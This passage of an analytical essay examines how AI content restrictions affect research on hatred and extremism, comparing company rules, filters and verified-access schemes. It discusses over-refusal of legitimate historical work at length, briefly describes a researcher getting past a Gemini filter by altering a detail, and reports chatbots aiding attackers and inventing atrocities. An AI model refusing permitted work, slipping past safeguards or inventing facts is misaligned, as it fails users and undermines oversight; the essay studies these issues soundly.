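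AI companies' threats have become more visible in 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, warn that people who break or circumvent the company's rules and safeguards may lose access. The word "circumvent" could worry careful researchers. For example, Tekgürler got Gemini to translate a blocked passage by changing a girl's age, and a historian who did the same in ChatGPT could not be sure that OpenAI would consider it harmless.

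On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that it also gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals are rising. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which might help.

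Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports a second referral within six weeks, over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa also says that Anthropic has not published a threshold for such reports.

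Neither of these cases involved research. Two hundred referrals in three months is also tiny compared with the number of ChatGPT users, so a historian's risk is probably very small. But a mistaken report could have severe consequences, and without a published threshold or breakdown, a nervous graduate student has no good way to estimate the odds. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reports that OpenAI will tell parents when it bans a linked teenage account for breaking its rules on violence. This may give pupils another reason to be careful, since a 15-year-old may not know that an essay on genocide shouldn't break those rules.

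How users have responded to these policies is unclear. The closest evidence concerns Facebook, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused data from 87 million profiles. Penney cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to *Chilling Effects*. Of those surveyed, 42% said the scandal had changed their behaviour on Facebook, including 25% who said they censored their posts and 10% who said they had deleted or deactivated an account. About a quarter said they had also changed how they used other social media. These results are self-reported, and social media posts are more public than conversations with an AI assistant. But the survey suggests that one company's conduct can also make people more careful when they use its competitors' services.

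OpenAI's October announcement might also allow a better test. The company said ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as Bot Mutiny puts it. Researchers could treat this as Penney treated the Snowden leaks, and compare the number of questions about mass attacks with the number about an topic such as earthquakes, before and after the change. They should count only the first question in each conversation, because a refusal would cut short the questions that follow. This would require OpenAI's records. Without them, researchers could still check whether views of the matching Wikipedia articles rose, which would suggest that people had left ChatGPT but were still interested in the subject. The gradual introduction of the limits would make any effect harder to see.

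### What researchers did after a block

The main studies of AI refusals have tested models or asked the general public for ratings. None has followed scholars, teachers or journalists to see whether AI restrictions made them change their topic, wording or tool. There may be a small, little-known survey of one profession.

There are, however, several individual accounts of people who changed their methods and still finished the work. Tekgürler switched to other models, as did Wuhrmann and colleagues. Lipphardt and colleagues did without Gemini as a judge, and the Ukrainian outlet Babel gave up its video avatar.

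These four cases are evidence that determined people can get past a block, but the sample is biased because a historian who gave up would have had no paper in which to mention the filter. All four also involve obstruction rather than deterrence. The clearest account of someone holding back for fear of a penalty is still Riccardo Valle's, which concerned Twitter.

A better study could ask a random sample of historians about their most recent project, including which sources they considered giving to an AI tool and why they decided against any of them. In a thesis, Penney studied how copyright takedown notices affected 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts. An AI company could similarly follow accounts after a warning and compare them with accounts that narrowly avoided one. An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign students to a strict or a permissive assistant,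 let them choose their own essay topics, and check whether students with the strict assistant chose milder ones.

### Other reasons for staying away

Even if such a study found that scholars of racism avoided AI, the filters might not be the reason. Some may have switched models. Arena users almost always preferred a real answer to a refusal, and someone who can get one from a competitor has little reason to drop a subject. A single company's records would show these people leaving, which could be mistaken for a drop in research. Studies of Google searches after the Snowden leaks had the same weakness, because worried users could move to another search engine.

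Others may be reluctant to use AI for anything. Some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed doubted that chatbots were credible, worried about bias, or missed human empathy. British journalists worry about accuracy and public trust. A historian might share all of these doubts without ever encountering a filter. That historian would probably avoid AI for eighteenth-century tax records as well as for reports of lynchings, so any study should ask about both kinds of material.

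University ethics rules and terrorism law can also keep people away from material, or from using AI on it. An ethics committee may forbid researchers to send confidential testimony to a company, however permissive its model is. Years before ChatGPT, the British Library refused to house material on the Taliban for fear of prosecution, and scholars in Europe faced accusations of supporting terrorism because they possessed research materials on extremist groups, according to an article in The Intercept. The article also cites a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America in which one in six writers said they had curbed what they wrote for fear of surveillance.

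The table shows how a study might tell these explanations apart.

| Reason for avoiding an AI tool | Still works on the subject? | Avoids the tool for harmless sources too? | Likely effect if the company loosens its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects refusals or a penalty | Sometimes | Usually not | Gradual return, if users hear about it |
| Has switched to another model | Yes | Sometimes | Some return |
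| Distrusts AI in general | Yes | Yes | Little or none |
| Ethics rules or terrorism law | Sometimes | Only if the sources are confidential | None |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same person. A doctoral student who studies the far right might distrust chatbots, worry about terrorism law, and have read about OpenAI's referrals to the police. If the student then chose a safer topic, even they might not know how much the AI company's rules had influenced the choice.

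## What do the restrictions protect, and what do company rules allow?

Companies restrict hateful and violent material because some people use chatbots to reinforce their hatred or plan attacks. The companies' written rules still allow most of what historians, journalists and teachers need, including translations of racist sources. When a scholar's request is refused, the cause is therefore often something else, such as a separate filter or a setting that another business chose.

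### The case for restrictions

Conversations with chatbots are private, so nobody else is there to object when a user tries out an extremist idea. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested how ten chatbots respond to such users. The study comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The prompts concerned antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and imitated people at three stages: first encountering extremist ideas, becoming more convinced of them, and moving towards action. The researchers analysed about 1,800 responses and scored the risk of each from one to five.

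Gab.ai's fringe chatbot, Arya, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. Mainstream chatbots did so about one time in 30, and more than half of them challenged or redirected hateful ideas. Their average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and their safeguards did not grow much stronger as the imaginary user moved closer to violence. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation.

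A rate of one in 30 can still mean many high-risk answers on a large service. If one in 10,000 of 300 million users raised such ideas once, the service would give 1,000 high-risk answers. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the test can't show that any answer made a real person more extreme.

The high-risk answers most often endorsed a conspiracy theory and less often incited violence directly. A filter that looks for slurs and threats could easily miss a polite answer endorsing the claim that a hidden group runs the banks. Making that filter stricter would block more historical pamphlets, which are full of slurs, but might stop few of these answers.

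The evidence on planned violence is more alarming. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, most of the chatbots usually helped would-be attackers. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation of a school attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. The attacker might have acted without a chatbot, but that is a poor reason for a company to allow such conversations.

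AI can also spread falsehoods about atrocities. In its 2024 warning about the Holocaust, UNESCO covered distortion as well as oversimplification, and one of its examples was a Nazi campaign to drown Jews that ChatGPT had invented. Deniers could use an invented atrocity to cast doubt on real ones. Content filters offer little protection, because a sober paragraph about an event that never happened contains nothing hateful. Early chatbots often added moral commentary to answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, but such commentary doesn't correct the facts either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a more relevant change. In August the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help when a question assumes that the gas chambers were a myth.

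Restrictions also make sense because a wrongful refusal usually wastes a few minutes of a scholar's time, while helping an attacker could kill people who never agreed to take that risk. And people can falsely claim to be doing research.

This difference in costs can justify a filter even if most of its blocks are mistakes. Suppose each correct block prevents an amount of harm *H* and each wrongful block causes a loss *L*. The filter does more good than harm when

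*H* / *L* > wrongful blocks / correct blocks

In the earlier invented starting case, blocking does more good than harm only if a correct block prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. For the extra blocks that came from lowering the threshold, a correct block would have to prevent more than 141 times as much. Blocking requests for help with an attack could easily meet both conditions.

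However, *H* includes only the harm that the block prevents. Someone who can't get bomb instructions may have to give up, but a neo-Nazi who can't get a pamphlet translated still has the pamphlet and can try another tool. A threshold that makes sense for bomb-making is therefore hard to justify for translating old pamphlets.

Companies can also reduce wrongful flags without missing much more hate speech. The commercial filters that Hartmann and colleagues tested both flagged acceptable text and missed hate speech, and moving a threshold reduces one mistake only by increasing the other. But teaching GPT-4 the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it removed most of its wrongful flags and barely reduced its detection of hate speech. A company that wants to protect both scholars and the targets of hatred should work on that distinction before it debates thresholds.

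### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. The detailed rules below come from the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, so some of the wording may have changed.

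Under OpenAI's rules, a model must not generate hateful content about protected groups, but may quote or depict it for critical, analytical or educational purposes without endorsing it. A model must not praise or aid violent extremist movements, but may discuss them factually or critically in news reporting, historical analysis and education. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override these two rules. OpenAI also allows extreme gore in historical and news contexts.

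In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to a history lesson, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as extremist propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. OpenAI rejects another answer that quotes the same line and says only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. The model therefore has to add some criticism of its own. That would suit most lessons, but a historian with 500 leaflets would not want the same criticism repeated for each one.

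The historian can rely on a separate rule about transformation requests. A model should translate, summarise or classify text the user supplies, even if it would normally refuse to write it. The next table applies OpenAI's rules to a museum with an antisemitic pamphlet from the 1930s.

| Museum's request | Result under the 2025 rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text, which the museum has pasted in | Allowed | The museum already has the text |
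| Sort its claims into religious, economic and racial ones | Allowed | Classification counts as a transformation |
| Explain how it tried to persuade readers | Allowed | This is critical analysis |
| Find the pamphlet by its title and translate it | Refused | The user has to supply the text |
| Fill in the words lost where a page is torn | Refused | The model may not infer missing parts |
| Write a new pamphlet in the same style for a display | Refused | A research purpose does not justify new hateful text |

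The torn page is a case where the rule is too broad. It makes sense to stop a model from completing a partial bomb recipe, but a curator who asks for three missing words of a 90-year-old pamphlet is doing ordinary restoration work. The line between correcting a text and completing it is also hard to draw. OpenAI lets models improve the grammar of a supplied text, but restoring a word that a scanner has garbled involves both correcting an error and filling a gap.

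Sexual content involving minors is the only category a model may not produce even as a translation. This could affect the museum, because Nazi propaganda often accused Jewish men of assaulting girls. OpenAI allows non-graphic discussion of such abuse in educational contexts, so a model could describe the accusation but not translate a graphic version. The ban protects children from harm, and the museum can ask a human translator to complete the passage.

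OpenAI justifies the transformation rule by arguing that a user who already has a text gains little extra ability to do harm, especially since other tools can translate it. This is the same point as the one about *H*. The argument is incomplete, because a translation can bring propaganda to people who could not read the original. But a propagandist has so many other ways to translate a German pamphlet that a refusal would prevent very little harm.

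Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 version also has a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what people want. This could help a curator who has been discussing an exhibition for weeks, but it might work against someone who has mostly asked about massacres, if the model draws the wrong conclusion.

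### The limits on past attacks

On 30 October, a day after the new Model Spec, OpenAI announced limits on information about mass attacks that apply whatever the user's reason for asking. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will no longer piece together how someone carried out an earlier attack, for example by listing the weapons or explaining where they came from. Nor will it give detailed comparisons of the harm done in different attacks. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

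A criminologist who compares attacks could therefore get a refusal because OpenAI's rules forbid the answer. That would obstruct the research, but it would not be a false refusal. The limit may prevent some harm, because some attackers study earlier attacks, although it also covers details available elsewhere online. It would be much harder to justify if it stopped a reporter from getting a summary of a court judgment they had pasted in.

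ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A scholar who spends a month reading killers' manifestos could look fixated, and might avoid the subject to protect their account.

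### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic gives its models more room for judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for the whole group. The constitution's few absolute bans cover extreme harms, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but do not cover hateful text.

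If 1,000 people pasted in the museum's pamphlet and asked for a translation, most would probably be historians, students, or people who had found it among a grandparent's papers. A few might admire the pamphlet, but they would gain little from a translation. Claude should therefore translate it, and the same reasoning suggests it should also fill in the torn words.

The drawback is that a judgement is harder to predict than a rule. A curator complaining about a refusal can cite OpenAI's sentence about translation. With Claude, the curator would have to argue that the model weighed the harms and benefits badly, and it might weigh them differently the next day. Claude's constitution does, however, warn against needless caveats, moralising, and assuming bad intentions on little evidence, which are the main complaints about soft moderation.

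Anthropic's usage policy once banned all lobbying and campaign content. When the company narrowed the ban in 2025, it admitted that the rule had limited legitimate policy research and civic education. The ban concerned politics, so it isn't direct evidence about how companies treat racist sources. But it shows that written rules, as well as faulty filters, can obstruct legitimate work, and that a company can correct such a rule after users complain.

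Google has both a policy on prohibited uses and filter settings. The policy bars hate speech and the promotion of violent extremism, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. The museum's translation clearly has such a purpose, but Google's filters can't apply the exception because they score the text without information about its purpose.

The filters' settings therefore matter more to the museum than the policy does. Most of the pamphlet should get through if the adjustable filters are off, which is the default for newer models. The built-in protections could still block a passage about the assault of a girl.

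### Why practice can differ from the rules

All three companies' texts support translating the pamphlet, but the museum could still get a refusal, partly because training does not make a model follow its rules perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. It said the same about the 2026 version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. *SpecEval* (2025) measures this gap by testing models against their makers' published rules, using other models as judges. AI judges have disagreed widely about softened answers, so such tests are probably more reliable for plain refusals.

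A filter outside the model can also block a request that the model would have accepted. The Model Spec does not govern these filters. OpenAI says it may block specific requests or monitor unusual activity at a system level, partly because the model often lacks the context to detect misuse. The model lacks that context when, for example, someone sends hundreds of suspicious requests from several accounts. For a single translation, however, the filter may have less context than the model, because the model received the curator's explanation and the filter may have scored only the pamphlet.

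OpenAI already asks its models to separate pasted text from the user's own words, to protect against hidden commands. A model must treat quoted text as information, ignore any instructions in it, and try to work out where a quotation begins when the user has not marked it. A model that does this well has much of what it needs to distinguish a user who is quoting racist material from one who is expressing racist views.

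A business that deploys a model can add its own restrictions. A museum might buy a translation app whose maker has told the model to avoid offensive language, and the maker could also use OpenAI's moderation tools to screen text before it reaches the model. In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives such businesses broad latitude and trusts that those with overly strict rules will lose customers. This works for people who can choose another app, but does little for a pupil whose school chose the chatbot or a reporter whose employer has approved only Copilot. For example, pupils could not have changed SchoolAI's instructions for its Anne Frank chatbot.

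Older models are another source of refusals. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October but left it available to software developers. An app built on an older model can keep refusing the same requests long after the company has rewritten its rules, and users may not be able to tell from the app's name which model it uses.

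### Remedies that need no identity check

A partial answer can serve both safety and research if the user knows what is missing. When someone asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the Islamic State, OpenAI wants the model to decline openly, then offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how communities can counter them. That would give a teacher preparing a lesson on recruitment much of what they need. If the class needed a real example, the teacher could take one from an archive, where the law allows, and ask the model to analyse it.

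This is very different from the vague cooperation that participants preferred to a flat refusal in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Such vagueness is ruled out by Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should not give a weakened answer while pretending that it is complete. In a translation, the model can mark where it left something out and explain why, so that nobody mistakes the result for the whole document.

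Chatbots' explanations of their own refusals are often false, so the explanation should come from the system that made the decision. If a filter blocked the text, the notice should name the filter, the category it applied and the passage that triggered it, and the chatbot shouldn't generate its own explanation. Software that processes thousands of documents should receive the same information as a code for each item, so that a researcher can count the failures and check whether they are biased.

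A notice could also tell users that the company allows historical analysis and that the block may be a mistake. That would give a nervous teacher a reason to try again instead of dropping the source, as they might if the notice read only "This request breaks our policy." Under Penney's theory, this should reduce the chilling effect, and it would be easy to test.

The main objection is that detailed explanations help people get around the filter. That is a good reason to keep explanations short when a request is about weapons, but when it is about a pamphlet the user already has, the information is of little use to anyone with bad intentions.

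Adjustable thresholds are most useful to researchers who process large collections. They let a historian allow more hateful text through while a children's app keeps a stricter filter. But the settings have to cover every category that a source might trigger, as the test on the Ottoman memoir showed. Researchers also need a setting that lets everything through but still reports the scores, which Gemini's "off" setting does not report.

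Most teachers and reporters use a chat window, which has no such settings. Some companies limit the settings even for software developers, as Microsoft did when it required approval to switch filters off. A company could offer adults a simple option for historical or journalistic material that applied only to text they supplied. It would not need to know who they were, because they would get a translation or summary of text they already had. Some people would use the option dishonestly, but by OpenAI's own reasoning they would gain little beyond what an ordinary translation tool could give them.

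The same option would be a poor way to handle an Islamic State manual with bomb-making instructions. A translation could teach a reader to make a bomb, so the company would have good reason to ask who wanted the translation.

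## Would verified access for researchers, journalists and teachers work?

An AI company can check users' identities, employers or projects and loosen restrictions for those who pass. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer this kind of verified access to security researchers, and OpenAI offers it to biologists. A similar scheme for work on prejudice could help with a few risky tasks, such as translating an Islamic State manual, and protect researchers' accounts. But it would be a poor way to decide who may translate a racist pamphlet, because many people with a good reason to ask could not easily prove it, and refusing the others would prevent little harm.

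### How access controls would work

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that AI companies should rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a user's explanation in the chat. The paper's opening example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer might ask this, and so might someone trying to hide a virus from the immune system. The wording doesn't reveal which, and either person could invent a reassuring story.

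1. The company and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate, and viral surface proteins are high.
2. They choose a check for each category. Basic knowledge needs none, CRISPR protocols need proof of identity, and surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Existing identity services cost less than $2 per user.
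3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to and looks up whether the user has passed the check. A separate classifier could do this. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of the model, so that the system can see when the model uses it, but this idea is entirely theoretical.
4. The response depends on the risk and on the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confident, the system refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, it may let the model write the answer, but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it. Repeated violations could bring tighter restrictions.

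Verification is useful because it can reduce the share of malicious requests. In the earlier invented example, cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% raised the number of wrongful blocks for each correct one from 5.5 to 55.5. If verification reduced the share by as much, the company would have a good reason to loosen the filter for verified users.

The third step would be the hardest to apply to hateful text. A translation of a 1930s pamphlet can look almost identical to a new pamphlet in the same style, so a system that checked only the output would require the same proof for both. To tell them apart, the system would also have to check whether the user had supplied the text in the request.

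### Whether a tier could increase refusals

Wybitul argues that access controls can reduce wrongful refusals, but not increase them, if the company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can then either accept the refusal, as before, or pass a check and get an answer, and nobody else is affected.

The argument is sound as long as the company keeps refusing the same requests. But once a tier exists, refusing becomes cheaper, because the company can tell dissatisfied customers to apply for access instead of fixing the filter. Suppose the company used to refuse a share *r* of legitimate requests and now puts a share *g* behind a check. If verified users make a share *v* of those requests and always get an answer, then

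share of legitimate requests refused = *g*(1 − *v*)

This is lower than before only if *g*/*r* is less than 1/(1 − *v*). The table uses invented figures, with *r* at 5% and *v* at 20%, and assumes that verified and unverified users ask similar things.

| Case | Requests behind the check | Refused, all users | Refused, unverified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tier | – | 5% | 5% |
| Tier covers the same requests | 5% | 4% | 5% |
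| Tier covers a quarter more | 6.25% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Tier covers twice as many | 10% | 8% | 10% |

With these figures, the benefit disappears once the company requires verification for 25% more requests than it used to refuse. Any increase beyond what it used to refuse leaves unverified users worse off, and they would probably include most teachers.

Wybitul also considers requiring verification for material that is now open. The framework would do this in some fields because it refuses ambiguous requests by default, partly to stop people from splitting a dangerous question into several that look harmless. As an extreme case, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But a virologist might face the check all day, as might a historian of the Holocaust if a company required it for questions about atrocities.

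The evidence on whether this has happened is unclear. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 together with automated monitors, which it warned might affect legitimate security work. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading models. However, the models had also become better at hacking, so companies might have added restrictions, or withheld the models, even without a tier.

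Some refusals in biology may be older than the tier. The subscriber who started the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* on OpenAI's forum had reported a similar problem about a year earlier. A better test would be to send the same prompts from an unverified account before and after a company launches a tier, much as AI Watchman does with Wikipedia pages. A company could also promise never to require verification for translating historical sources.

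### Telegram's list of researchers

The messaging app Telegram offers the clearest precedent for verified access in work on extremism. Researchers it banned in November 2019 could get their accounts back by emailing from an institutional address with their phone number, a short biography and a link to proof of who they were. Zelin, one of those researchers, was reinstated quickly, and dozens of colleagues he spoke to had similar experiences. He reports that repeat bans have not been a problem since Telegram created its list of approved researchers.

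Telegram's list protects accounts but does not unlock any text, so Telegram never has to judge whether a document is suitable for a particular scholar. Its weakness is that scholars must email from an institutional address, which Riccardo Valle could not have done because he had no institution when he lost his Facebook and Instagram accounts.

When Zelin asked researchers what companies should do, the most common answer was to copy Telegram. He suggests that members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which had 26 member companies in June 2023, share an anonymised list of researchers, and that independent researchers be able to apply to join it. Researchers would not have to prove themselves to each company separately, but anyone wrongly left off the list would have no protection at any of the companies. Zelin notes that the members all appear to be based in the West, so researchers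 would still lack protection on other platforms.

### Microsoft's approval process

Microsoft lets customers apply to switch off the filters on its Azure AI service only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. The filters cover hate and violence, so an approved university could use this route for research on prejudice, but a good research purpose alone would not make it eligible to apply.

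*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a Scottish startup that handles sensitive data. The startup had already set the filters to block only high-risk material, but they still blocked one prompt, even after it removed everything anyone might misread. It then applied to have the filters loosened. Microsoft rejected the application, giving only the reason "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

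One case isn't enough to tell how often Microsoft rejects applicants. But the startup had no way to qualify, whatever it wanted to do with the data, and a small archive of survivors' testimony could be rejected in the same way.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has the most experience of verifying users. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or to exploit them, and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had hampered good-faith work. In April the company began offering a more permissive model, at first only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Vetting inevitably favours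 some users over others, at least until everyone who qualifies has access.

In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack.

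| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the general-purpose model still refused. OpenAI intends Daybreak Red for requests this advanced, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how well Daybreak Blue handles everyday security work. But the result suggests that verifying historians and then only switching off a filter may do little if the model itself still refuses. The Llama models in the gun violence study often refused even without a company filter. Verification would help more with a model that is already willing to translate hateful text.

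Verified users can also lose their access. In August 2026 five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked theirs, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify their identities again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user who had held access for more than a month reapplied as instructed and was told they were ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original error but said they could not restore the earlier approval. Another user failed three times and could not try again.

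People with problems are more likely to post on a support forum, so the thread can't show how many users were affected or how many got their access back. It does show that a company can know it made a mistake and still have no working way to correct it for some people. For a scholar halfway through coding 10,000 extremist posts, losing access could be worse than never having had it, because the second half would need a different tool.

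Since September, individuals have also needed a physical security key, and OpenAI warns that they can lose approval if they stop using one. This requirement is reasonable for a tool that can break into computers, but it would be an extra burden with little purpose for someone translating pamphlets.

OpenAI's biology programme is stricter. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission. Applicants must confirm that they have a named person responsible for insider threats and will report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from a breach of the terms, and OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion. The approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", but few secondary schools could sign such an agreement for one lesson.

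The biologists in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* complain most about this focus on organisations. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's system blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity of cells changes during a viral infection. An American doctoral student had already given OpenAI proof of identity but could not apply as an individual, and proposes a yearly check of applicants' backgrounds, qualifications and publications. Another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread. These are unverified complaints from annoyed customers, but the programme is for organisations, according to OpenAI's form.

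Companies can verify individuals, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity, but the results can be inconsistent. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that OpenAI's programme rejected them even though the identity check had succeeded, while Anthropic's comparable programme accepted them instantly.

None of these AI programmes lists hate speech, extremism or atrocity as a field people can apply under. Companies may have private arrangements with some institutions, but historians have no equivalent application form.

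### Matching the check to the risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) offers a more flexible model. It sets a different check for each level of risk, and a lighter check when people use a tool through a hosted service instead of downloading it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the framework after interviews with developers, funders and other experts.

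| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason to use it |

The lightest check requires an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of the user's affiliation. Users who must give a reason for wanting access might also have to join a video call and point to publications. For a specific project, the reviewer might ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague of the user.

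Checks can be lighter on a hosted service, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the host can watch for unusual use and keep its safeguards in place. If translating old propaganda counts as low risk, then by the framework's logic anyone could do it on these services without a check.

### People without credentials

The most serious objection to verification is that it favours people who already have advantages. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Freelancers may have no institution at all. Schoolteachers have one, but its staff may never have heard of ORCID, the researcher registry that Wybitul suggests using. The doctoral student's proposal has the same problem because it includes a background check. The student admits that the check would be easy for Americans and apologises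 to colleagues abroad for including it.

A company could accept other evidence, such as published articles, a letter from an editor, or a school's staff page. It would need people to assess this evidence, as one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees recommended. A large company could afford this. If 50,000 people applied in a year and each application took 20 minutes, reviewing them would take nearly 17,000 hours, which is full-time work for about nine people. Smaller companies would struggle more, and reviewers would need to read many languages.

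Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who cannot get the usual certificates. This would help only if reviewers had the authority to approve access. The support staff who dealt with OpenAI's revoked accounts could confirm the error but not reverse its effects.

### Deciding who is a journalist

Verified access for journalists requires someone to decide who qualifies. If a company accepted only the staff of registered news outlets, it would exclude freelancers and exiles. If it relied on government press cards, a government that persecutes a minority could decide who could use AI to document the persecution. If it accepted anyone with a website, it would let in neo-Nazi bloggers who call themselves reporters.

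For most tasks, a company can assess the request instead of deciding who counts as a journalist. A request to summarise a leaked chat log is the same whether it comes from a newspaper, a blogger or a worried parent. Where a check is necessary, the company could ask for evidence of relevant work, or for someone accountable to vouch for the applicant, without defining journalism. It would still have to make some political judgements, for example about a partisan outlet that reports on extremists it partly agrees with. An outside panel could hear appeals in such cases, though its members would also have political views.

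### Names attached to sensitive questions

Verification links a person's legal name to what they ask. Someone who reads jihadist propaganda for a living might reasonably worry about who could see that record. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. The extremism researcher Meili Criezis felt it was risky to give Telegram even a username and a fake number, but did so because there was "no other option".

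The two main theories of chilling effects predict different results. Schauer's theory implies that verification should reduce the chill, because an approved researcher is less likely to be wrongly penalized. Penney's implies that it could also increase the chill, because people become more cautious when they feel personally observed. Daniele Garofalo, who was terrified that each post would get him blocked, might feel safer on a list of verified users, but being listed might make a doctoral student feel much less safe in a country that prosecutes people for possessing terrorist material.

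An AI company could reduce the privacy risk by having a university library or press association confirm who each applicant is and issue a code. The company would see the code but not the applicant's name, and the library or association wouldn't see the questions. Anyone who obtained both sets of records, perhaps through a court order, could still match them, and the text of the questions might itself identify the user. People who pay by card have already given the company their names, so they would lose less privacy through verification than people with anonymous accounts.

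### How much safety verification would add

Failing a verification check would seldom stop a neo-Nazi from using hateful text, because it is already easy to find and translate. But checks could prevent serious harm by keeping unverified users from information that may be hard to find, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

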